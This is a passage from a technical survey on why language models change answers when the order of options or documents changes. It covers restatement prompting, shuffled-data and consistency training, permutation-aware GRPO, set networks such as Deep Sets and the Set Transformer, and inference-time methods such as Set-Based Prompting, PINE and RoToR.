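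The audit found some evidence of such justifications. A model judge labeled 58 percent of 126 flips on text and visual questions as content rationalization, in which the tested model argued from the content for whichever answer it gave. This percentage is rough because the judge saw only short excerpts and its agreement with two other judges was only fair.

### Rewriting the evidence first

Paruchuri and colleagues also tried a prompting method called canonicalize-then-answer. The model first restates the evidence in a standard form, and the software puts this restatement before the question. The table shows flip rates over six orders.

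| Test | Model | Normal prompt | Restatement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evidence | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 30% | 18% |
| Medical evidence | Gemini-Flash 3 | 26% | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro options | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 9% |
| Commonsense options | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 6% | 7% |
| Visual math options | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 29% | 29% |
| Visual math options | Gemini-Flash 3 | 35% | 35% |

Only one row shows a real improvement, and it may overstate the effect. Each test had 50 or 100 questions, and in the audit's noise control the same model changed its answer on 20 percent of the medical items when nothing was restated.

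The method also can't guarantee that the answer is independent of order, because the model reads the evidence in some order before writing the restatement. If two orders lead to different restatements, the final prompts still differ. Software that sorts the passages alphabetically avoids this problem because it produces the same prompt whatever the original order.

Adding a second technique, in which the model reconciled several passes, raised the flip rate on medical evidence from 18 back up to 29 percent for Gemini-Pro and from 30 to 40 percent for Gemini-Flash. Paruchuri and colleagues suspect that the extra passes introduced new noise.

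Larger thinking budgets lowered the flip rate on hard questions. Raising Gemini-Pro's budget from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens lowered its flip rate on medical evidence from 41 to 28 percent. On the easier MMLU-Pro, the flip rate stayed at 10 to 11 percent regardless of budget.

### Can a causal transformer undo a shuffle?

A model could make itself order-independent by first putting its input into a standard order internally. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) prove that a causal transformer can't do even an easier version of this, no matter how many layers it has. In their version, the model receives a shuffled list with an exact description of the shuffle and has to reproduce the original list in its internal vectors.

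Suppose the list "red, green, blue" is shuffled into "blue, red, green". Positions 1 to 3 of the input describe the shuffle, and positions 4 to 6 hold the shuffled items. The model has to restore the original order at three consecutive positions. Since there are only six positions, red has to end up at position 4 or earlier. But red enters the network at position 5, and the causal mask stops position 4 from receiving anything from position 5 in any layer. The description doesn't help, because it specifies where the items go and not what they are. The same problem arises with every shuffle that changes the order, since restoring the list requires moving at least one item to an earlier position.

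Alur and colleagues give two solutions. The first is to remove the mask, so that two attention layers are enough. One layer copies the description of the shuffle to the positions that hold the items, and the next uses it as attention weights, so that each output position gets the item that belongs there. When trained on lists of ten items, a small two-layer network without a mask solved the task almost perfectly, while one with a mask did no better than guessing.

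The second way keeps the mask and adds blank "scratch" tokens after the list. Each blank can attend to the whole list, so the first can fetch red, the second green and the third blue. Two layers are again enough, and the content of the blanks doesn't matter.

Reasoning tokens also come after the list, so Alur and colleagues conjecture that they help partly by providing this kind of space, even when their text is meaningless. That would fit the logic puzzles in which models restated the conditions before solving them. It remains a conjecture because the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them, and the training experiment didn't include scratch tokens.

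The theorem is also limited to a simplified transformer with only attention layers, and it rules out only one way to achieve order-independence. In the earlier "tea milk rice ?" example, the question mark had the same value in both orders after one masked layer, although the network never restored any order. A final token that attends to the whole list can compute something like a sum or an average without a sorted copy of it.

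### Training on shuffled data

The simplest training method is to show the model the same questions with their options in different orders. Liu and colleagues tested this on a decision model, which returns a probability for each option without writing text. They built it from Qwen3-1.7B and trained it on 891,107 examples, with the correct option equally common in every position. They trained some versions on the data several times, with a new random order each time. In the table, the drop is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model got right in every tested order.

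| Training | All seven tests: accuracy / drop | Three unseen tests: accuracy / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9 / 10.4 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| Two passes, new orders | 68.6 / 9.8 | 58.7 / 11.8 |
| Four passes, new orders | 67.7 / 9.5 | 57.1 / 12.0 |
| Four passes, same order | 67.1 / 14.2 | 56.9 / 16.8 |

Shuffling reduced the drop by almost 5 points compared with the same amount of training in a fixed order, but hardly at all compared with the baseline. Repeating the data apparently made the model more sensitive to order, and shuffling did little more than offset this. On an unseen test with 60 options, four shuffled passes raised the drop from 11.0 to 15.1 points. These figures understate the problem, because a question with $K$ options was tested in only $K$ of its possible orders.

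### Penalizing disagreement

Training on shuffled data rewards the right answer in each order separately, while a consistency loss penalizes differences between the model's outputs for different orders of the same input. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a decision model for European languages, gives results for both. Adding reordered copies of the data, along with other new training data, lowered the flip rate only from 13.6 to 13.1 percent. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a consistency loss lowered the flip rate from 10.5 to 6.8 percent but also reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

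For worked examples, Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, combined two losses in a method called InfoAC. The first addresses the causal mask, which keeps an example at the start of the list from drawing on the others. It pulls the example's vectors there toward those that a frozen copy of the model computes for it at the end. The second is a consistency loss on the last token, from which the model predicts its answer:

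$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-\cos(h_i,\bar h)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the last token's vector under order $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average over the $m$ orders in the batch. The loss is zero when all these vectors point the same way. Neither loss uses the correct answers, which makes the method cheap to apply but also means that a model could satisfy the second loss by being consistently wrong.

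Xiang and colleagues tested ten examples in 20 random orders. They took the questions that a majority vote over the orders got right and measured the share that the model got wrong in at least one order. For a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, this share fell from 57 to 16 percent on movie reviews with five labels, and from 75 to 10 percent on recognizing duplicate questions. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly on both.

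The benefit carried over to other numbers of examples, though less well to long lists. After training with ten movie-review examples, the share fell from 56 to 16 percent with four examples, but only from 64 to 39 percent with fifty. There is similar evidence from arithmetic. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) trained models on varied versions of questions at two levels of difficulty, and these models outperformed those trained with other methods in all tested orders at four levels.

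### Permutation-aware GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If a model always answers a question correctly when the input is in one order and always incorrectly when it is in another, all the answers to each prompt get the same score. No answer is then above average, so the model learns nothing from either prompt.

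Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, fix this by putting all orders of a question into one group. With $P$ orders and $N$ answers per order, the cross-permutation advantage of answer $i$ in order $t$ is

$$A^{(t,i)}=\frac{r^{(t,i)}-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $r^{(t,i)}$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all $P\cdot N$ rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, with rewards of +1 and −1 and equally many answers in each order, the correct answers now have an advantage of about +1 and the wrong ones of about −1. Training can therefore push the model away from its mistakes in the bad order.

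The method also adds a consistency reward. For multiple-choice questions, an answer gets +1 if it matches the most common answer across the whole group, and −1 if it doesn't or if there is a tie. The total reward multiplies this by a weight $\lambda$, then adds +1 or −1 for correctness and small terms for length and format. With $\lambda=1$, the value used in the paper, a correct answer in a mostly correct group gets 2 points. If most of the group agrees on a wrong answer, that answer gets 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a correct answer that disagrees. With $\lambda=2$, the wrong answer would get +1 and the correct one −1. The consistency reward therefore helps a model that is usually right but can hinder one that is usually wrong.

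Zheng and colleagues trained on human comparisons of chatbot answers and on MMLU's training questions, using five of the 24 possible orders when there were four options. They tested on other benchmarks in every possible order. For the two judging tests, MT-Bench and JudgeBench, consistency in the table is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. For GPQA's science questions, it is the share of orders that produce the most common answer.

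| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 25.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JudgeBench | 34.8 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 40.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 56.3 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 45.5 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 48.2 | 63.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, MT-Bench | 83.4 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
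| Qwen3-32B, JudgeBench | 62.1 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 59.9 | 74.3 | 75.1 |

Ordinary GRPO and the permutation-aware version both helped on questions the models hadn't seen in training, but ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the gain. The permutation-aware version adds as much as 9 points for the smaller models and about one for the largest. The largest model still reverses a quarter of its JudgeBench verdicts when the input order changes.

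The trained models may also have learned something narrower than order-independence. In training, the letters stayed in alphabetical order while the contents moved. When Zheng and colleagues instead changed only the letters or only the order of the rows, the trained Llama model's consistency on another judging test, PreferenceBench, fell from 87 percent to 63 and 67 percent, respectively. Neither change affects which answer is better, but the model hadn't been trained on either.

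### Low flip rates are not guarantees

Training lowers the probability of a flip on inputs like those in the training data, but good test results don't prove invariance on other inputs. Suppose a trained model shows no flips on 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Its flip rate on questions from the same source, under the same test, is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A service that answers a million such questions a day could still have up to 3,000 flips a day. The bound doesn't apply to questions from another source, in another language or with more options.

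Tests that use random orders are even less informative if someone can choose the order. In *Set-LLM* (2025), a fine-tuned Gemma 2B answered 55 percent of a set of science questions correctly when the order was random, but only 24 percent when an adversary picked the order for each question.

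## What do networks built for sets guarantee, and what do they give up?

Training can make changes of answer rare, but some networks rule them out by design. *Deep Sets* proposes a simple design with three steps. An encoder network $\phi$ turns each element of the set into a vector, the vectors are added together, and a decoder network $\rho$ computes the output from the sum:

$$f(X)=\rho\Big(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\Big).$$

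Reordering the elements only reorders the terms of the sum, so the decoder receives the same input and returns the same output. This holds for any $\phi$ and $\rho$, whether their weights are trained or random.

Adding things up can lose information, since 3 + 5 equals 4 + 4. So it's not obvious that a network of this form can compute every permutation-invariant function.

### Encoding a whole set in one number

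*Deep Sets* proves that this form is enough whenever the elements come from a countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite texts form such a collection. The proof gives element number $c$ the code $4^{-c}$ and adds the codes. For sets of positive integers, each of which can serve as its own number, this gives:

| Set | Sum of the codes | Sum in base 4 |
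|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| {1, 3} | 0.265625 | 0.101 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.328125 | 0.111 |

In base 4, the digit in place $c$ is 1 if $c$ belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The decoder can therefore recover the whole set from the sum and apply any function to it. For example, the position of the last 1 gives the largest element.

This code fails if elements can repeat, because four copies of 2 have the sum 4 · 1/16 = 1/4, the same as a single 1. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, fix this by assigning each element a prime number $p$ and using $-\log p$ as its code. The sum then determines the product of the primes. If 1 gets the prime 2 and 2 gets the prime 3, the collection {1, 1, 2} has the product 2 · 2 · 3 = 12, and no other collection has this product because 12 has only one prime factorization.

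The theorem is of little use for real networks, because the decoder has to detect extremely small differences between codes. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $4^{-1}+4^{-28}$ rounds to $4^{-1}$, so the set {1, 28} gets the same code as {1}. Numbering real inputs can take far larger numbers than 28, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts of two tokens. Neural networks also generally compute continuous functions, whose output changes only slightly if the change in input is small enough. Wagstaff and colleagues therefore argue that a useful theorem has to require the encoder and decoder to be continuous, which leads to a much stricter result.

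### Two weights per layer

A network that scores answer options needs equivariance instead of invariance. An ordinary layer takes a list $x$ of $n$ numbers and computes $\sigma(\Theta x)$, where $\Theta$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed function, such as the sigmoid, that acts on each entry separately. *Deep Sets* proves that this layer is equivariant exactly when output $i$ has the form

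$$\sigma\Big(\lambda x_i+\gamma\sum_j x_j\Big),$$

with the same two weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for every element.

Only two weights remain because equivariance requires $\Theta_{ij}=\Theta_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$ for every permutation $\pi$. A permutation can take any diagonal entry to any other, so all diagonal entries must be equal. Off-diagonal entries must all be equal for the same reason. No permutation takes a diagonal entry off the diagonal, because $\pi(i)$ and $\pi(j)$ are equal only if $i$ and $j$ are, so the two values can differ. With ten elements, this leaves 2 free weights out of 100.

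With $\lambda=2$, $\gamma=1$ and no $\sigma$, the layer maps (3, 1, 2) to (12, 8, 10). Swapping the first two inputs also swaps the first two outputs, giving (8, 12, 10). These layers can be stacked, and they work for lists of any length. If the elements are vectors, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ become matrices.

In one experiment, a network with three equivariant layers had to find the odd one out among 16 photographs of faces, 15 of which shared two attributes that the other lacked. It succeeded on 75 percent of the test sets. When the researchers replaced the equivariant layers with ordinary ones of the same size, accuracy fell to chance, 6.3 percent. The ordinary network did no better on its training data, so it failed to learn the task rather than failing to generalize to new faces.

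### PointNet: taking the maximum

Laser scanners and similar sensors represent an object as an unordered set of points in space. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) encodes each point separately and then takes the maximum of each feature over all points. If three points are encoded as (2, 7), (5, 1) and (3, 4), the result is (5, 7). The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the points, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to their number.

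The third point in this example supplies neither maximum, so deleting it doesn't change the output. With $K$ features, at most $K$ points determine the output. This helps explain why accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points when half of the 1,024 points were missing. However, three identical elements give the same result as one, which would be a problem if the number of documents supporting a claim mattered.

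Qi and colleagues compared several ways of handling order on a benchmark with 40 types of object.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, points unsorted | 24.2% |
| Ordinary network, points sorted | 45.0% |
| Recurrent network | 78.5% |
| Weighted sum, weights computed from each point | 83.0% |
| Average | 83.8% |
| Maximum | 87.1% |

Sorting the points removes the dependence on order as completely as taking the maximum does, but it gave barely half the accuracy. In two or more dimensions, no sorting rule always keeps nearby points close together in the list. A tiny shift can therefore move a point to a distant position in the list, where an ordinary network applies different weights to it.

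### The Set Transformer: comparing elements

The encoders in Deep Sets and in PointNet's basic design process each element separately. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* illustrates the drawback with a list of ingredients. An encoder that processes one ingredient at a time can encode garlic and vanilla but can't capture that they clash, so the decoder has to compute this from the sum.

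*Set Transformer* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) instead uses attention without a causal mask or position encodings. This attention is equivariant and lets each element's vector depend on all the others. To get a single output, the network adds a learned query, called a seed, which assigns an attention weight to every element, and then takes the weighted average. Reordering the elements reorders the weights in the same way, so the average stays the same.

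Full attention among $n$ elements requires $n^2$ scores. To reduce this number, Lee and colleagues introduce $m$ learned vectors called inducing points. The inducing points attend to the elements, and the elements then attend to the $m$ results, for a total of $2nm$ scores. With 1,000 elements and 16 inducing points, that is 32,000 scores instead of a million.

In one test of interactions between set elements, a network received 6 to 10 images of handwritten characters and had to count how many different characters they showed.

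| Encoder | How the network combines the elements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each image alone | Average | 43.8% |
| Each image alone | Attention | 45.7% |
| Attention between images | Average | 56.6% |
| Attention between images | Attention | 60.4% |

Most of the gain came from letting the images interact in the encoder, as expected for a task that requires spotting duplicates. Attention in the final step helped more when the task was to sort images into four groups. On clouds of 5,000 points, the Set Transformer with inducing points was slightly less accurate (87.8 percent) than a network that encoded each point separately and averaged the results (89.3 percent). Lee and colleagues suggest that large clouds contain enough information without complex interactions. The design is still in use, and *From Mice to Trains* (2026) covers it as a tool for Bayesian inference on graph data.

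### How many dimensions the sum needs

If the encoder and decoder must be continuous, a single number is no longer enough to represent every function of a set. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that for sets of $M$ real numbers, the sum needs at least $M$ dimensions. Their proof uses the maximum, one of the simplest invariant functions.

Suppose a network of the Deep Sets form computes the maximum of any $M$ numbers exactly. If two sets have the same sum of codes, the decoder gives them the same output, so they have the same maximum. Now replace that maximum in both sets with the same very small number. Both sums change by the same amount and remain equal, so the second-largest numbers must also match. Repeating this step shows that the two sets are identical. Different sets must therefore have different sums, so the sum contains enough information to recover the whole set, even though the network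 only has to output the maximum.

The lists of $M$ numbers in increasing order form an $M$-dimensional region. A continuous function can't map such a region into fewer dimensions without sending two different points to the same point, just as a square can't be flattened onto a line without overlaps. The sum therefore needs at least $M$ dimensions.

$M$ dimensions are also enough. For two numbers, the encoder can return $x$ and $x^2$, so the decoder receives $s=x_1+x_2$ and $q=x_1^2+x_2^2$. The larger number is then

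$$\frac{s+\sqrt{2q-s^2}}{2}.$$

The set {3, 5} has sum $s=8$ and sum of squares $q=34$, so its larger number is $(s + \sqrt{2q - s^2})/2 = (8 + 2)/2 = 5$. The set {4, 4} has the same $s$, but its $q$ is 32. For any $M$ numbers, the sums of their first $M$ powers are enough to identify the set.

An approximation may need far fewer dimensions. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* gives a formula that approximates the maximum with just one:

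$$\frac1a\log\sum_i e^{ax_i}.$$

The error is at most $(\log M)/a$, or 0.03 for 20 numbers and $a=100$. Some other functions can't be approximated this way. One sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them, so that 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the sum has even one dimension too few, the network's worst error on this function is at least as large as that of always guessing the same value. A network that sorts its input first can compute the function with a single linear layer, so the best way to achieve invariance depends on the task.

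These limits concern the hardest functions, and a given task may need fewer dimensions. When Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to estimate the median of a set, adding dimensions helped only up to a point. That point rose roughly in proportion to the size of the set but stayed below $M$, probably because the networks learned to estimate the median for data like their training data instead of computing it exactly. In practice, larger sets call for more dimensions, but having enough doesn't guarantee that training will find a good encoder and decoder.

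Segments of text are usually represented by long vectors, so the sum needs more dimensions than it does for single numbers. For $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, Syed, Nambiar and Siegel (2026), in *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, prove that the sum needs at least $d(n-1)$ dimensions. Earlier work showed that $2nd+1$ are enough. For 20 documents represented by 1,000 numbers each, the minimum lies between 19,000 and 40,001. If the encoder processes pairs of documents, as in one form of Janossy pooling, their lower bound for this example is only 67, but nobody has shown that 67 dimensions are enough.

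### Does invariance make a network less capable?

Siegel, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning*, compare how large different networks must be to approximate an invariant function. If the function's output changes at most in proportion to its input, an ordinary ReLU network needs on the order of

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{nd/2}$$

parameters for an error of $\varepsilon$. They prove that Deep Sets achieves the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that transformers do so for equivariant functions. By this measure, building in the symmetry costs nothing.

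In 2022, Zweig and Bruna found functions for which networks that encode elements separately have to be exponentially larger than networks that compare pairs. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the rate, which describes what happens as the error shrinks for a set of fixed size. The rate leaves out constant factors, which can be very large and can grow with the size of the set.

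The rate is also not very informative about text. For four points in a plane, halving the error takes about 16 times as many parameters. For the 20 documents in the earlier example, halving it would take $2^{10{,}000}$ times as many, with or without built-in invariance. Practical networks succeed only because real tasks are much easier than the worst case. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to reveal differences at realistic sizes, and suggest that the benefits of built-in symmetry may lie more in learning from less data.

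### Why language needs order within segments

If a network treats all its tokens as one set, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" are the same input, and no amount of training can make it distinguish them. Such a network is called a bag-of-words model. A Set Transformer's output is guaranteed not to depend on input order, which suits a cloud of points but makes the network unsuitable for processing a sentence token by token.

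A network that reads text made up of several segments needs to be sensitive to word order within each segment and invariant to the order of the segments. The six words in "dog bites man" and "cat chases mouse" can be arranged in 720 ways, but only two of these keep both segments intact. A network can meet both requirements if $\phi$ is an order-sensitive network that reads one segment at a time and only the step that combines the segments is invariant.

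This design makes it harder to combine information from different segments. Concluding that Alice is wozz requires both "Alice is fum" and "If fum, then wozz", but the network encodes each premise separately. If the encoder doesn't have the question either, its vector has to preserve every detail that might be needed to answer any question. *Deep Sets* allows the encoder to receive extra information such as the question, and attention between the segments' vectors can model how they interact. But representing each segment as a single fixed-length vector may still lose the exact wording of a long document.

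The answer is usually a sequence too, so the decoder still has to generate its words in order. A new set network would also lack the abilities that a language model gains from training on vast amounts of text, with a causal mask and usually position encodings. The networks described here learned only narrow tasks from scratch, such as classifying shapes from about 10,000 examples.

### What a guarantee by construction covers

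Unlike a test, a proof by construction covers every input and every order, including questions in other languages and orders chosen by an adversary. It also holds for all weights, so further training can't break it, while automated verification has to be repeated whenever the weights change.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't always use. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Adding the same codes in a different order can therefore change the last digits, which could reverse the choice between two nearly tied options. Software can avoid this by sorting the codes before adding them. Taking a maximum doesn't cause this problem because it involves no rounding.

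The guarantee also applies only to the segments as the developer defines them. If each option includes its letter, swapping the contents of A and B creates a different set, so the network can still have a label bias. If the developer wrongly treats a sequence, such as a series of undated dose changes, as a set, the guarantee causes errors.

Invariance doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It may even make mistakes harder to notice, because users can no longer detect an uncertain answer by reordering the options and asking again.

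## Can a pretrained transformer be made order-independent?

Several research groups have tried to make existing language models invariant to input order instead of training a set network from scratch. A model's output depends on order because of its causal mask and position encoding, and the software that runs the model can change both without changing the weights.

The examples below use a simplified prompt of seven tokens: the question "fastest", the segments "red car", "bus" and "old bike", and the word "answer". The model predicts its reply after "answer".

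### Isolating the segments

*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) presents Set-Based Prompting, which stops the segments from attending to one another and starts each at the same position number. The table shows each token's position and the other tokens it can attend to.

| Token | Ordinary position | Can attend to | Set-Based Prompting position | Can attend to |
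|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastest | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| red | 2 | fastest | 2 | fastest |
| car | 3 | fastest, red | 3 | fastest, red |
| bus | 4 | fastest, red, car | 2 | fastest |
| old | 5 | fastest, red, car, bus | 2 | fastest |
| bike | 6 | fastest, red, car, bus, old | 3 | fastest, old |
| answer | 7 | all the others | 4 | all the others |

Moving "bus" to the front of the list changes its row in the ordinary model but not with Set-Based Prompting. As in Deep Sets, the network encodes each segment separately and combines the encodings later, here in the tokens after the set.

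Position numbering for the text after the set continues from the end of the longest segment, so twenty documents use no more position numbers than the longest of them. In one example, Llama 2 7B was given an article of about 6,000 tokens, which is longer than it was designed to handle. The model produced garbled output when it read the article as a single sequence, but summarized it correctly when the researchers split the article at its headings and treated the parts as a set.

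*Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models* (Ratner, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents an earlier version of the idea, intended mainly to allow this longer input. It divides a long list of worked examples among several windows that can't attend to one another. No shared text comes before the windows, so the question has to move to the end. The positions are then 1 and 2 for "red car", 1 for "bus", 1 and 2 for "old bike", and 3 and 4 for "fastest answer".

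With three windows, a 178-billion-parameter model improved from 55.3 to 70.9 percent on a 77-class task. This is weak evidence about the effect of order, because three windows hold three times as many examples. Each window also contains many examples in a fixed order, so the output is guaranteed to stay the same only when whole windows are swapped. *Positional Overload* (2025) describes another training-free method that puts several texts at the same positions.

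### A proof by induction over layers

One proof covers all these designs. It shows that reordering the segments does not change any token's vector after any layer. A token here means a particular word in a particular segment, such as "car" in "red car", wherever that segment stands in the list. The proof requires that reordering also preserve, for every token $t$, the set $V(t)$ of tokens that $t$ can attend to and the position numbers that the model uses when $t$ attends to another token $u$.

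Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token and, with absolute encodings, on its position number, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds before some layer. The model computes each query, key and value from a single token's vector, so these are the same in every order. The attention weights $\alpha_{tu}$ depend only on these queries and keys, the position numbers and the set $V(t)$, so they are the same too. The attention output

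$$a_t=\sum_{u\in V(t)}\alpha_{tu}v_u$$

therefore has the same terms in every order, and at most their sequence changes. The residual connection and the feed-forward step treat each token separately, so the claim also holds after the layer. By induction, it holds after the last layer, where the vector for "answer" determines the probabilities of the next token. Generated tokens can attend to the whole prompt and have the same positions in every order, so the argument extends to the rest of the reply.

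The proof of order independence is incomplete if only the positions are changed. Under the ordinary causal mask, "bus" can attend to "red" and "car" if it follows them but not if it comes first. Its vector can therefore differ after the first layer, and that difference can change the vector for "answer" in the second.

Changing only the mask leaves the model sensitive to order through its position numbers. With ordinary numbering, "bus" is three places before "answer" in the original order and five places before it when "bus" comes first, so rotary encoding already gives the pair a different attention score in the first layer.

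McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the changes to the mask and the positions separately on 20 MMLU subjects. Changing the mask brought the accuracies for the normal and reversed option orders much closer together than changing the positions did, though the size of the effect varied between models.

### Letting segments attend to one another

The proof can also hold when segments attend to each other. PINE, a method by Wang and colleagues, lets every segment attend to all the others, while words within a segment still attend only to earlier words in that segment. "Bus" can then attend to "red", "car", "old" and "bike" in every order of the list.

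The difficulty is choosing the position numbers. In training, everything a token can attend to comes before it. PINE imitates this by treating each segment as the last one whenever its own tokens are attending. It sorts the other segments by importance and places the most important one nearest. The importance of segment $D_2$ to segment $D_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{|D_2|}\sum_{i\in D_1}\sum_{j\in D_2}\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

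where the softmax runs over the keys, without any position encoding. Dividing by $|D_2|$, the number of tokens in the segment, keeps long segments from ranking high merely because of their length. Each attention head in each layer computes its own scores, as does each token after the set.

RoToR, the method of Yoon and colleagues, sorts the segments only once, for example alphabetically, and uses this order throughout the network. When a segment's tokens attend, RoToR rotates the order until that segment is last. The table shows the position numbers for the example, with made-up importance scores for PINE. "Fastest" is always at position 1 and "answer" is always at position 7.

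| Attending token | PINE | RoToR |
|---|---|---|
| in "red car" | old 2, bike 3, bus 4, red 5, car 6 | bus 2, old 3, bike 4, red 5, car 6 |
| "bus" | red 2, car 3, old 4, bike 5, bus 6 | old 2, bike 3, red 4, car 5, bus 6 |
| in "old bike" | red 2, car 3, bus 4, old 5, bike 6 | red 2, car 3, bus 4, old 5, bike 6 |
| "answer" | old 2, bike 3, bus 4, red 5, car 6 | bus 2, old 3, bike 4, red 5, car 6 |

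Both methods satisfy the conditions of the proof. PINE calculates importance from vectors that, by the induction hypothesis, are the same in every input order, so the positions are the same too. RoToR's positions depend only on the text of the segments.

PINE's argument fails if two segments have equal importance scores, because the software may then break the tie by their order in the input. Yoon and colleagues found that ties are common. Without position encoding, the scores fall in a narrow range, and the 16-bit number format bfloat16 is too coarse to separate them all. With 30 documents, an average of only 17.3 scores were distinct. In RoToR, two segments tie only if their text is identical, so swapping them makes no difference.

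Yoon and colleagues also object that PINE changes the positions from one token, head and layer to the next, which never happens in training. RoToR's positions are more regular. RoToR is also faster because it doesn't calculate importance scores, and with 30 documents it took 43 percent less time than PINE.

RoToR's fixed order is still arbitrary. In the example, "red car" is always nearest to "answer" because the sorting is alphabetical. With 20 documents, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.0 percent accuracy with alphabetical sorting and 58.8 percent with reverse alphabetical.

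### Accuracy without retraining

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Set-Based Prompting on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, its accuracy was within the range for ordinary prompts for every model except the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. That range is generous, because it runs from the share of questions the model got right in both the original and the reversed order to the share it got right in at least one. If a model gets 50 percent right in both orders and another 20 percent right in only one, the range is 50 to 70 percent. The model's average accuracy across the two orders is 60 percent, so a method could score 10 points below that and still be within the range.

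In a stricter comparison with all 24 option orders on MMLU, Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order for the Llama 2 models, but only about as well as the worst order for Llama 3. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect three causes of lost accuracy: the model does less computation, segments can't use information from one another, and the input differs from anything in training. With Set-Based Prompting, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 lost most of its advantage over the base model, which suggests that the gains from instruction tuning are especially sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

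Wang and colleagues tested some of these changes separately by having Llama 3 8B judge pairs of answers to reasoning problems from RewardBench.

| Segments can attend to one another | Positions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Later to earlier (ordinary model) | Ordinary | 65.3% |
| No | Ordinary | 55.9% |
| No | The same for both segments | 56.5% |
| Both ways (PINE) | By importance | 73.4% |

Isolating the two answers from each other lowered the score by 9 points, and also giving them the same positions made almost no further difference. The drop in this test therefore came mainly from losing the comparison between segments, which makes sense because a judge has to compare answers. Repeating position numbers had little effect.

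The gain from PINE is less certain than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested the ordinary models with the better answer always first, always second and placed at random. The next table includes the average of the first two results, which should be close to the result for random placement.

| Model | Ordinary, random place | Ordinary, average of both places | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 48.4 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
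| Qwen1.5 4B | 54.1 | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 59.3 | 58.2 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 66.8 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 68.2 | 75.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 78.0 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.3 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.9 | 84.1 | 87.6 |

Four models scored 5 to 9 points lower with random placement than the average of the two placements, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Wang and colleagues measure PINE's gain against random placement and report 8 to 10 points in most cases. Measured against the average of the two placements, Llama 3 8B gains almost nothing and Qwen1.5 72B loses 7 points, but the other seven models gain 1 to 10 points.

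On all of RewardBench, PINE's reported gains are 0.6 to 5.1 points, except for Qwen1.5 72B, which lost about one point. Some models became slightly worse at following instructions, for instance solving the user's problem instead of comparing the answers. PINE also raised accuracy on R-GSM, the reordered school math problems, by 12.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.3 points for a 110-billion-parameter model.

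PINE took about twice as long as an ordinary run for judging and about eight times as long with 20 documents, although its code wasn't optimized. For a pair of answers, a developer could instead run the ordinary model in both orders in about the same time. Llama 3 8B scored 69.0 percent on the reasoning problems this way, compared with 73.4 percent using PINE.

### Many documents

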